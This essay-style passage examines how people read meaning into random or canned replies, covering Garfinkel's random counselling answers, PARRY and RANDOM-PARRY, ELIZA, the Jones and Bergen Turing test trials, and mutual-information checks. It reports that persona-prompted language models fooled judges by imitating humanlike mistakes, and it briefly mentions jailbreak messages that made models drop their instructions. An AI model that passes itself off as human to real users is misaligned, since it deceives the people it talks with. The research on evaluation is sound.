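Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy as a way of advising people about personal problems. Each student met an experimenter who posed as a trainee counsellor. The student described a serious problem and then asked yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor listened from the next room over an intercom, waited for a standard time and said "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no." The student then unplugged the line, so that the counsellor could not hear, and recorded some comments before asking the next question.

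Garfinkel had used a table of random numbers to set the answers beforehand, half of them yes and half no. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same series of answers. He told them that most people wanted to ask at least ten questions.

He printed two of the sessions in full. One student, who was Jewish, had been dating a girl who was not, and suspected his father disliked it. The other was doing badly in physics and wondered whether to switch to mathematics. They asked ten and twelve questions respectively, and both received the same first nine answers.

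| Answer | The first student had asked whether | The physics student had asked whether |
|---|---|---|
| No | he should go on dating the girl | he should change his main subject |
| Yes | he should discuss it further with his father | he could get a physics degree, given that it required nuclear physics |
| Yes | he should still date her if his father said yes but didn't mean it | he could improve his study habits |
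| Yes | his mother should then find out what his father really thought | he had enough incentive to get the degree |
| No | he should tell the girl about the trouble at home | he could study successfully at home |
| No | it would be fair to ask her to convert if they married | he should come in to study every evening |
| Yes | they should bring up their children in a neutral religion | he should study in the campus library |
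| No | they should move away from both families | he could develop good enough study habits and incentive |
| No | they should tell the children about the difference or hide it from them | he could still get a physics degree |

Both students took the answers as advice about their own problems. The first said that the answers "had a lot of meaning to me" and that most were what he would have told himself. The physics student went on to ask whether he should leave college (yes), whether he would get a commission in the Air Force (yes) and whether he would ever get a degree in anything (no). He concluded that it was rather foolish to go on working for a degree, and added that he had felt all along that he didn't need one to be an inventor.

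The students supplied this advice themselves, since each question contained a complete recommendation for the counsellor to accept or reject. When the physics student asked about studying at college in the evenings and heard "no", he reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." Garfinkel found that students very commonly credited the counsellor with a thought they had put into the question. All ten were surprised afterwards to learn how much they had contributed.

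People could find meaning in a "yes" or "no" even when the question didn't allow for one. The first student's ninth question asked whether to tell the children about the religious difference or let them believe there had never been one. The answer was "no", which doesn't reject either option in particular. He took it to mean that they should tell the children, and agreed, because the children would find out anyway. A student who favoured keeping quiet could have agreed with the same answer.

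### How the students dealt with contradictions

The answers soon conflicted. The counsellor advised the first student to stop seeing the girl, and two questions later to go on seeing her even if his father only pretended to approve. The student said he was surprised and had expected a "no", but he didn't mention the earlier answer. He suggested instead that the counsellor was "not quite aware of my dad and his reactions". The physics student was told in the third answer that he could improve his study habits and in the eighth that he could not. He accepted the eighth and responded as if the counsellor had changed position, asking whether, on that basis, the counsellor still believed he could get a physics degree.

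Garfinkel reports that students explained answers that did not fit by supposing that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not know enough about the problem, or that they had phrased the question badly. If an answer seemed incomplete, they blamed the limits of this way of giving advice, or waited for a later answer to make its meaning clear. Sometimes they kept the answer and decided that they had really been asking a different question. Later answers also changed what students thought earlier ones had meant, and could settle questions they had never asked.

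These explanations show the difference between welcoming a reply and finding it sensible, which are easy to confuse. The first student expressed surprise or doubt about four of his ten answers, but he accepted all ten as sensible replies to what he had asked. People often disagree with an adviser without doubting that the adviser has heard them. Ten answers are too few to establish a rate, but they make the 99 per cent assumed earlier for an uncritical judge seem less far-fetched.

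### When students became suspicious

Some students wondered whether the experiment was a trick, but fewer tested whether it was. Garfinkel gives no number for either group. Suspicious students were temporarily unwilling to continue, and for a while the answers seemed to them to match their questions only by coincidence. They found it hard to keep seeing the answers this way, and many saw the sense of an answer "anyway". An answer that made good sense usually eased their doubts, which were least likely to last when the answers agreed with what a student already thought and wanted to do.

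Suspicion is therefore a poor safeguard, because students are least likely to question a random series of answers that happens to match their preferences.

Even the suspicious students rarely worked out that somebody had chosen the answers before hearing the questions, an idea they found very difficult to grasp. They suspected that the counsellor was deceiving them and took each answer as further evidence of this. Deceit was a more natural explanation than chance because it still gave every answer a purpose.

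Neither student in the two printed sessions asked a question whose answer they already knew, which is how Turing's interrogator exposes a machine that guesses at playing cards. Neither repeated a question in the same words. The physics student asked three times whether the counsellor was still there, but the responses probably reassured him. The experimenter truthfully answered "Yes" twice and came back into the room the third time. These responses did not come from the random series, so the counsellor was not a perfect random responder. The student had evidence that somebody was listening, but none that the listener was ignoring the content of his questions.

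### The documentary method of interpretation

Garfinkel explained the students' behaviour with what he called the *documentary method of interpretation*, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person using this method treats what they see or hear as a "document", or sign, of an underlying pattern they already suppose is there. They use the sign to fill in the pattern, and then use the pattern to interpret the sign.

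The first student assumed from the start that a counsellor was thinking about his problem. He took answers he agreed with as evidence that the counsellor understood the situation, and answers that surprised him as evidence that the counsellor did not know the people involved. He stated both conclusions in his closing remarks, and used each to interpret the same answers that had suggested it. No series of answers could have counted against his assumption, because he could explain both the answers he agreed with and the ones that surprised him.

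The students also relied on what they thought everyone knows about families and colleges. The first student, told not to move away from both sets of parents, agreed that running away from the issue would not solve it. Garfinkel argued that, for the students, judging whether advice was sound was the same task as finding a normal, respectable meaning for it. Advice that fitted familiar ideas about how to behave seemed correct for that reason.

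This reasoning is circular, but Garfinkel thought that people, including professional sociologists, reason this way all the time. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, his experiment exaggerated the vagueness of ordinary talk to show how people usually understand each other, not to show them making sense out of nonsense. A friend who says "yes" to a complicated question also leaves the listener to work out what the "yes" covers.

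That seems right, but ordinary conversation allows correction. When the counsellor told the physics student to study in the library, the student asked, "Which library?" The line was unplugged, and the rules would have prevented an answer anyway. A real adviser who can speak freely may say that the student has misunderstood, and the student then has to revise the pattern he thought he saw. With a random counsellor, he can keep building on his interpretation indefinitely without meeting anyone who knows it is wrong.

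### What the counselling experiment leaves uncertain

Garfinkel called his experiment a demonstration, and it had no control group. He could have given ten more students a counsellor who listened and gave honest yes-or-no answers. If those students had been as surprised, suspicious and content with their advice as the first ten, the experiment would show that people cannot tell random answers from real ones in this setting. Without this comparison, it shows only that students can carry on a session with random answers. They might have noticed fewer contradictions and had fewer doubts with a real counsellor.

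The 1959 paper doesn't compare random answers with any others, so it also can't show whether participants were more satisfied with random ones. Eisenmann and colleagues report that participants in the yes-or-no experiments often were, and they attribute this to the extra work that people put into making sense of random answers. The 1959 paper describes students who praised and criticised their advice and who were "intensely chagrined" when they learned of the deception.

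All ten students completed their questions without difficulty, but ten is a small sample. Even if one student in four would have given up, all ten would still finish about one time in eighteen. The procedure also encouraged students to find sense in the answers, because Garfinkel asked for comments after every reply, and someone who has to comment on a "no" will usually look for a reason behind it.

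The students also had good reason to trust the counsellor, because they believed that a psychiatry department had arranged the session and that he would do his best for them. Garfinkel later wrote of "Trust Conditions", which Eisenmann and colleagues explain as the assumption that everyone in an exchange is following the same rules and is competent until they show otherwise. A judge in Turing's game has no such reason for trust, because the judge knows from the start that one of the players is a machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who want advice than about people trying to catch an impostor.

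### Later versions

The first student called his counsellor Mr McHugh. This may have been the sociologist Peter McHugh, whose book *Defining the Situation* (1968) used the random-answer procedure to study how people work out what kind of situation they are in. In 1985, Oldman and Drucker compared the counselling design to talk "with the simplest of programs" (quoted by Eisenmann and colleagues). The comparison is apt because the counsellor's part needs only two replies and a list that sets their order.

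By then Garfinkel had tried the idea on a computer. He had studied ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and in 1969 he worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, with LYRIC, a teaching program that could run similar scripts. He and a student, William Korn, wrote a script called GABBER to imitate a psychoanalyst. As a joke, it answered "Your what?" to sentences containing "my", such as "I'm having problems with my mother". They then wrote two more scripts, PERM01 and PERM02, which randomised the program's written responses so that nobody could predict them from GABBER's.

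These scripts extended the yes-or-no experiments from single words to whole sentences. Eisenmann and colleagues describe only trial runs, fifteen of which survive, and think the work probably stopped when a grant application failed. Garfinkel and Korn knew how the program worked and were often trying to make the conversation break down. In one run, Garfinkel typed mostly hesitations such as "Uh" and "Well", to which LYRIC replied "I understand perfectly. Tell me more" and, at the end, "Machine down". Runs like this don't show how an unsuspecting person would have interpreted the randomised scripts.

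Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, a chapter on the impressions that simple programs make, argues that Garfinkel's illusion survived because the students heard only "yes" or "no", which let them go on believing that a person was considering their problems. He thinks that even slightly more varied answers, such as the stock replies of a "magic 8-ball", would have been inappropriate so often that the illusion would have collapsed in almost any sustained exchange. He adds that the way a program's replies go wrong helps people guess how it works. A misplaced "no" doesn't help them, because it looks the same as an appropriate one.

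His general point is convincing, but the magic 8-ball is a poor example. The toy's answers, such as "It is certain", "Very doubtful" and "Ask again later", all fit a yes-or-no question. A student who could reconcile "yes" with a later "no" could probably do the same with "It is certain" and "Very doubtful", and might find the non-committal answers even easier. Random answers would be much more likely to cause trouble if they were drawn from sentences that stated specific facts, such as where the speaker had been last week. Colby's group tested answers of this kind, though in a setting that made random answers easier to accept for a different reason.

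### PARRY and its random version

PARRY was a computer program that imitated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview conducted by teletype. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, explain how it chose its replies. It searched each remark for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and kept numerical levels for anger, fear and mistrust. Insults raised anger, threats raised fear, and both affected mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made sentence that suited these levels and the topic. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the current topic or introduced a new one.

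Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a computer and asked them which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf suspected that psychiatrists didn't know what to look for in a computer, so they repeated the test with 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both groups did about as well as if they had guessed.

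A version of PARRY that ignored the interviewer cast doubt on this apparent success. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes this version, RANDOM-PARRY, which chose among PARRY's sentences at random. Two psychiatrists interviewed RANDOM-PARRY. The group paired these transcripts with interviews of patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered the question about the machine, 34 identified it correctly and 35 did not.

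| Program | Readers | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY | Psychiatrists | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) |
| PARRY | Computer scientists | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) |
| RANDOM-PARRY | Psychiatrists | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) |

*Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter on the same research, concludes that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak." RANDOM-PARRY provided a comparison that Garfinkel's experiment lacked. Readers were no better at spotting it than at spotting PARRY, so their failure to spot PARRY was no evidence that its rules for interpreting remarks had made it convincing. PARRY's sentences and the setting might have been enough to convince them.

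### Why random replies could suit a patient

Random answers could seem to fit partly because PARRY's sentences were written for a guarded patient in a psychiatric interview, and many would suit several of the questions that psychiatrists usually ask. In one interview with ordinary PARRY, two of the replies would have fit better if they had been swapped. The doctor asked how it liked the hospital, and it answered, "I don't communicate very much with others." He asked whether other people there got on its nerves, and it answered, "I shouldn't have come here."

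Other sentences, such as "My name is Harold Smith" and a remark about crooked gambling at a racetrack, made sense as replies to very few questions. But odd replies were much less damaging here than in Turing's game, because the readers were comparing the machine with someone who had a psychiatric diagnosis. When a doctor asked one of the human patients what would help him, he said that he was getting sleepy and that "the number one guy" always had four and five letters in his last name. The doctor took this as evidence that the patient had a system of delusions.

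*Validation* also prints comments that psychiatrists recorded while interviewing ordinary PARRY, and some of their explanations resemble those of Garfinkel's students. When a doctor asked whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The doctor noticed that this did not follow, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He called another vague reply "a kind of evasiveness about my evasiveness", which he said was common in paranoid patients. Garfinkel's students had excused odd answers by supposing that the counsellor lacked information, whereas the psychiatrists could treat them as symptoms, and therefore as evidence that the patient was real.

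### Ratings that did separate the random version

The psychiatrists who received RANDOM-PARRY's transcripts also rated the replies for features including linguistic noncomprehension (failure to understand what the interviewer said), thought disorder (disorganised thinking) and bizarreness. RANDOM-PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on all three. Another 400 psychiatrists had received a similar request about ordinary PARRY, so the average ratings for the two versions can be compared.

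| Feature | Patients in the PARRY test | PARRY | Patients in the random test | RANDOM-PARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncomprehension | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

So psychiatrists could see differences between the transcripts, even though as a group they could not say which came from the machine. A reader who notices that one transcript is much stranger still has to decide what the strangeness means. Someone who expects computers to talk oddly will attribute the strange transcript to the machine, while someone who expects this of paranoid patients will attribute it to the patient. If readers divide evenly between these views, half of them will be right, the same share as if they had seen no difference.

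Colby and Hilf used the ratings to place the random version at one extreme and the patients at the other, with ordinary PARRY in between. They said PARRY performed significantly better than the random version on these features. Their comparison supports this for thought disorder and bizarreness, but the difference in noncomprehension was not statistically significant. This is surprising, since RANDOM-PARRY understood nothing. Only 25 psychiatrists rated it on this feature, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference. PARRY may also have misunderstood so much that ignoring the interviewer made little difference, or readers may have attributed the random replies to disordered thinking rather than a failure to understand.

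Ratings on specific questions gave more information about the same transcripts than a choice between human and machine did. Colby and Hilf wanted such ratings mainly because they showed where PARRY needed improvement, which that choice could not show.

### How far to trust the RANDOM-PARRY result

*Validation* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 63 per cent, roughly the range of true values consistent with the replies. That interval is for the share of psychiatrists who were wrong. For the share who were right, it should be about 37 to 61 per cent. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, but the interval is wide enough that readers might be able to identify the random version three times in five. The comparison with ordinary PARRY is even less precise, because with samples this small, the true success rates of psychiatrists against the two programs could differ by 15 percentage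 points or more.

Even this interval accounts only for uncertainty about the readers. They all judged material from just two interviews with RANDOM-PARRY, so one lucky run of replies could have affected many verdicts. Twenty interviews with a few readers each would have shown much more about how the program usually performed. About two thirds of the psychiatrists did not respond, so the figures would leave out any who gave up because they couldn't decide or who thought the answer too obvious to bother with.

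The readers also could not ask their own questions. They read questions that other psychiatrists had chosen, and in the ordinary PARRY study those interviewers were trying to diagnose a patient. Colby and Hilf had not told the interviewers about the simulation because they wanted to avoid irrelevant questions, which are the most likely to expose a program with a limited stock of replies. They report no verdict from the two psychiatrists who interviewed RANDOM-PARRY and could have followed up a strange reply.

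In their 1972 report, Colby and Hilf said that in an ideal test the judges would conduct the interviews themselves. They admitted that ordinary PARRY would fail such a test because its language and concepts were limited. RANDOM-PARRY would presumably fail sooner, because a judge who asked it to explain a reply would only get another random sentence.

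## How simple programs and language models fare in short conversational tests

A judge who holds the conversation can follow up a strange reply, which the readers of PARRY's transcripts could not do. People had been talking directly with a simpler program since the mid-1960s. *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could keep up a typed conversation without storing any facts about the world. Sixty years later, researchers still use it as a weak baseline for language models.

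### How ELIZA produces a reply

ELIZA scans a remark for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. The keywords and their rules form a "script" that anyone can rewrite, and the largest script at the time had about 50 keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. Weizenbaum suggested ranking "everybody" higher, because people who say it usually have somebody particular in mind. The program can then reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

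For many keywords, the program builds its reply from the person's own words. If someone types "It seems that you hate me", a rule splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program then drops "It seems that", changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds the ready-made phrase "What makes you think" to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "admire" or a misspelt word the same way, because the rule copies whatever stands between "you" and "me". Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner with a good ear who catches only a couple of words but wants to appear interested.

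If a remark contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's script has four, including "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you". These phrases suit almost any remark, as do the vague sentences in the random responder's stock.

ELIZA can seem insightful even when it finds no keyword in what the user types. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here". Much later, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend having made the user come. The program had stored the earlier sentence because the main keyword in it was "my", and it sometimes reuses a stored sentence when it finds no keyword. "Bullies" was not a keyword, so an unrelated word such as "bicycles" would have produced the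 same question.

ELIZA follows rules, except that when it stores a sentence, it chooses at random among four ways of introducing it later. It goes through its replies to each pattern in a fixed order before repeating any, so it is not a random responder. Its answer dependence is still low, because most of what a person types affects the reply only as words to copy.

### How people reacted to it

Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, but he gave no numbers and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He had also chosen a setting that favoured the program. ELIZA did best when users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a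 reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

Weizenbaum later gave the writer Pamela McCorduck another comparison, which *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes. At a cocktail party, people often reply suitably to something they haven't fully understood, and the conversation carries on. Weizenbaum thought this was necessary and didn't count as cheating. Shrager argues that he built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret what they read from a machine, and never meant it to be a conversation partner.

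According to Weizenbaum, people credit their conversational partner with knowledge and purposes, and explain away replies that don't fit. But they may give up this view of their partner when the explanations become too elaborate or start to contradict one another. Garfinkel's students, who got random advice, mostly finished their questions before reaching that point.

Eisenmann and colleagues report that some of Weizenbaum's office staff wanted time alone with ELIZA although they knew it was a program. In 1976, Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His staff's behaviour is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they may have wanted the privacy that Eisenmann and colleagues mention a machine offers. People who write diaries also want to be alone, without believing that the diary understands them.

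Garfinkel did not consider these reactions delusional. At Harvard in 1967 and 1968, he discussed the program with several of Weizenbaum's collaborators. In a March 1968 recording, he tells them that ELIZA supplies only "one half" of each exchange, and that nobody can see what it is doing "until you get the other violinist". Weizenbaum thought that explaining the program's rules removed the mystery. Garfinkel replied that the rules explain only how ELIZA changes text, while the user decides what the result refers to and what to type next.

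After a run with LYRIC, the similar program he used in Los Angeles, Garfinkel also noted how a finished transcript differs from a conversation as it first happens. Someone reading ELIZA's question about the bullies can look back up the page and work out how the program produced it, while the user has to answer the question and may, in doing so, invent the connection that the program lacked.

### The trials by Jones and Bergen

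Weizenbaum's account does not show how often ELIZA fooled people or whether the same people would have doubted a human being. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since measured both. In an exploratory trial, each judge talked to one hidden partner, either a person or a program, and the researchers tested many prompts (the instructions that tell a language model how to behave). According to *Who are you?* (2026), judges accepted OpenAI's model GPT-4 as human in 49.7 per cent of games with the best prompt, and accepted real people in 66 per cent.

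When judges talk to only one partner, a trusting judge can call everybody human, so GPT-4's score means little without the score for people. In the later trials, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge questioned a person and a machine at the same time and said which was the person. Because the judge could pick only one of them, trusting everyone no longer raised the machine's score. A first version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Large language models pass the Turing test*.

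Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes for both, or about two and a half minutes each. The judge then chose which one they thought was the person, rated their confidence and explained the choice.

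One prompt told the language model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other, the persona prompt, told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. A separate trial with 205 new participants allowed conversations of up to fifteen minutes. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. Judges guessing at random would do so half the time.

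| System | Time limit | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
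| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

In the five-minute rounds, LLaMA's 56 per cent did not differ significantly from guessing, while ELIZA and GPT-4o did significantly worse than that.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of rounds, which means they noticed a difference between it and a person but misread it. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in nearly three rounds out of four. People often say the judges could not tell the two apart, but then they would have chosen GPT-4.5 only half the time. LLaMA's score is harder to interpret. Its judges may have seen no difference, or they may have seen one and disagreed about what it meant, like the psychiatrists who read RANDOM-PARRY's transcripts.

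### What ELIZA's score says about the judges

A program might do well because it imitates people expertly or because the judges are gullible. Jones and Bergen raised this problem in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) and included ELIZA to address it. If judges reject ELIZA but accept a language model, the model must be doing something that ELIZA can't.

ELIZA's 23 per cent suggests that the judges could often, but not always, recognise a simple program. Suppose that in each round a judge either recognised the program or guessed. Since guesses are right half the time, judges guessed in about 46 per cent of the rounds with ELIZA and recognised it in the other 54. In the fifteen-minute trial, the same calculation gives 34 and 66 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because some judges may have had a reason to prefer ELIZA, such as an unhelpful human in the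 other conversation. One judge in the 2024 trial identified ELIZA correctly, with 67 per cent confidence, citing its odd responses and lack of effort to seem human.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 50 percentage points more often than ELIZA, so they don't believe that just any program is human. But the comparison can't show what made GPT-4.5 convincing. GPT-4.5 answered the judge's questions, which ELIZA barely does, and it wrote like a young person online rather than a therapist in 1966. Either difference could explain the gap.

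A random responder built from GPT-4.5's own messages would separate the effect of its style from the effect of its replies' relevance. The experimenters would collect the replies that GPT-4.5 gave to other judges under the persona prompt, and send one at random whenever a reply was due. The replies would have the same slang and spelling mistakes, but none would depend on what this judge had asked. If judges still chose this machine as the human in 65 per cent of rounds, GPT-4.5's 73 per cent would be very weak evidence of its ability to answer questions. If they chose it in 10 per cent, they must have cared a good deal about whether the replies fitted. This is a stricter control than ELIZA because it differs from GPT-4.5 in only one respect.

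RANDOM-PARRY, which answered at random, served as a baseline for PARRY, with embarrassing results. Weizenbaum had already asked in 1966 how an experimenter might make ELIZA steadily worse to find the point at which people stop believing in it. Jones and Bergen's weak systems were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which, unlike a random responder, both take the question into account.

The random version might do better than expected because of the persona. The 2024 prompt told the model to be very concise, not to take the game very seriously, to use slang and to make occasional spelling errors. A bored young person's reply of "not much, you?" fits many questions, and a judge will not be surprised if the next answer says as little. This persona may excuse a partner who tells the judge almost nothing, just as the therapist's role excused ELIZA's ignorance and the patient's diagnosis excused PARRY's odd replies.

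### More time

If language models passed by luck, their pass rate would fall sharply in longer conversations. A responder that got through five minutes without an unacceptable reply 40 per cent of the time would get through fifteen only about 6 per cent of the time. LLaMA, the only language model in both trials, scored 56 per cent in each. The trials had different participants, so a small effect of length could have gone unnoticed, but a drop that large could not have. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent, lower than GPT-4.5's 73, but they are different models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of conversation length.

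ELIZA's score fell from 23 to 17 per cent. One would expect this of a program with so few replies, but differences between the groups of judges could also explain such a small gap.

Results from other designs don't show a simple trend either. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when it was a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read online discussions and tried to pick out the ones between humans. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify, but Llama 3 70B fooled readers more often than GPT-4o did. The readers could not ask questions, so their results may not apply to a judge who can use the extra time to test a suspicion.

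### Who judged and what they asked

The undergraduates did slightly better than the participants from Prolific. UC San Diego's own account, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggests that students could question each other about shared experiences and details of the campus. This fits the earlier point that a specific reply to an unexpected question is much stronger evidence than general good sense. But naming the best place to eat on campus shows only local knowledge, and a person from another city would fail the same question.

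Knowing about language models did not seem to make participants more accurate. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses 557 pairs of these conversations to test language models as judges, notes that the original study also surveyed its participants. Their accuracy had no consistent relationship with their age, how often they used chatbots or how much they said they knew about language models. But people who say they know a lot are not necessarily experts, and Dolan mentions trials with computer scientists as future research.

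Most judges made small talk, asking what their partners had been doing that day, what they thought and how they felt. They tended to choose a partner who made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic or answered directly without sounding formal. These signs favour a model instructed to write casually. Turing foresaw part of this in 1950, when he suggested that a machine playing his game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away.

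In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and Bergen report that the most accurate judges said something unexpected or tried a "jailbreak", a message worded to make a language model abandon its instructions.

A jailbreak, however, exploits a peculiarity of language models. If a partner drops its persona when the judge tells it to ignore its instructions, the judge learns that it is a machine but not whether it understood the rest of the conversation. Similarly, someone could catch a human impostor by his accent and learn nothing about how well he understands the language.

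### What a pass is evidence for

Turing and Moor thought that success with a judge who can ask anything is evidence, but not proof, of thought. GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent gives their view some support, but the other results in the table weaken it. The same model scored 36 per cent when its instructions did not include a persona. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, even though it can discuss far more, so the test does not rank systems by conversational capacity.

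A defender of the test could reply that only passing counts as evidence of thinking, since Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail because it didn't sound like a person. That explains GPT-4o's failure well enough. But it also implies that GPT-4.5 went from failing to passing because it gained the right manner, while its ability to think presumably stayed the same. The defender can still say that the manner would not have been enough if the answers had been nonsense. That is plausible, and how far it is true could be tested with a control built from GPT-4.5's own shuffled replies.

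Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He points out that language models already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and that they won by making humanlike mistakes. He doubts this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. He also infers from the effect of the persona that models can seem human but are less good at working out how to do so. This inference is open to doubt, because the researchers did not tell the models what judges look for, and people might also struggle to convince a stranger that they were, say, a nurse. Jones describes the test as a game about lying, which models play well.

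For the 2024 trial, the researchers chose the prompt that had done best in the exploratory trial and tested it in new games. A prompt that had done well only by chance would probably have done worse the second time, so choosing the best prompt does not imply that their result was due to luck.

The philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026) makes a more general case for the imitation view in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, arguing that behavioural tests measure outputs and can't settle whether there is understanding behind them. She draws on Searle's "Chinese room", an imaginary case in which someone who doesn't understand Chinese produces convincing Chinese by following rules for arranging characters. She thinks language models rely only on statistical correlations that mimic human replies.

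Turing's answer to Jefferson applies here too, since other people's behaviour doesn't show with certainty that they understand either. Šekrst discusses this problem of other minds, but says that introspection as well as behaviour supports the belief that humans understand. Her objection would still apply if judges had questioned GPT-4.5 for a week and chosen it as the human every time. Bergen's view is easier to test, because it implies that changes in a model's style should affect its score more than changes in its abilities.

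Others think a pass mainly reveals something about the judges. Eisenmann and colleagues quote Shieber's 1994 remark that, since ELIZA, people have known that a test based on fooling people is "confoundingly simple to pass". Jones and Bergen can reply that their judges chose ELIZA as the human in fewer than a quarter of rounds, so fooling them was not that simple. This is a good reply to the view that judges accept whatever they read, but it is less effective against the claim that they have particular weaknesses, such as trusting a partner who misspells words, because ELIZA does nothing to exploit them. Shieber's remark is not a rejection of Turing's test, which he defended in 2007 on the condition that judges sample widely from everything they could ask.

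Jones and Bergen conclude that current systems can imitate people in short interactions, and that this raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence. Much of the reason is that judges make small talk, which an imitator built for ordinary questions can handle about as well as a system that understands.

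## Checking whether replies depend on what was asked

The judges in these trials were trying to tell people from machines, and many relied on spelling and tone. A judge who only wants to rule out a random responder can ignore style and check whether different questions would have led to different replies. A random responder fails this check even when its replies happen to fit the questions.

### Measuring the dependence

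Information theory measures answer dependence by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the question reduces our uncertainty about the reply:

*I*(*Q*; *R*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* given *Q*)

*H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the reply, in bits, when we don't know the question, and *H*(*R* given *Q*) is the average uncertainty that remains when we do. Knowing the question doesn't help us predict a random responder's reply, so the mutual information between question and reply is zero. Suppose a judge asks yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to half of them is "yes".

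| System | Uncertainty without the question | Uncertainty with the question | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Right three times in four | 1 bit | 0.81 | 0.19 bits |
| Always wrong | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information measures how much the replies depend on the questions, not whether they are correct, so the system that is always wrong scores as high as the one that is always right. The system that always answers "yes" scores zero, as a recording would, even though neither answers by chance.

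Mutual information depends on a system's probabilities, which a single transcript doesn't reveal. If a judge asks ten different questions once each and gets ten different replies, a naive calculation from the transcript gives about 3.3 bits for any system, including a random responder, because each question appears with only one reply. The judge can avoid this error by asking the same questions many times, or by using human knowledge of which replies suit which questions.

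### Mixing up the replies

A shuffle check is one way the second method could work. An experimenter writes ten questions beforehand, so that none refers to an earlier reply, and puts them to the hidden partner. The experimenter then mixes up the ten replies and asks a judge who has not seen the conversation to match them with the questions.

If the partner draws every reply independently from one stock, any reply is equally likely to follow any question. Each of the judge's ten pairings then has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, so the judge gets one right on average. The chance of getting none right is about 37 per cent, and the chance of getting four or more right is about 2 per cent. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 3,628,800, because there are that many ways to pair the replies with the questions.

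These figures don't depend on how well each reply reads. Vague remarks chosen at random might satisfy a lenient judge, but a judge trying to match each remark to its question would still do no better than chance.

Ten correct pairings would practically rule out luck, but they would not show understanding. A machine that repeated each question back would get a perfect score. ELIZA would probably do well too, since its reply "What makes you think I hate you" is easy to match to "It seems that you hate me".

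Replies may also depend on the questions because of someone other than the hidden partner. If an editor made a random responder retry each question until a reply fitted, a judge could easily match the published replies to their questions, but only because the editor had read the questions. An editor who corrected the spelling without seeing the questions could not have this effect, because processing a reply on its own cannot add information about the question.

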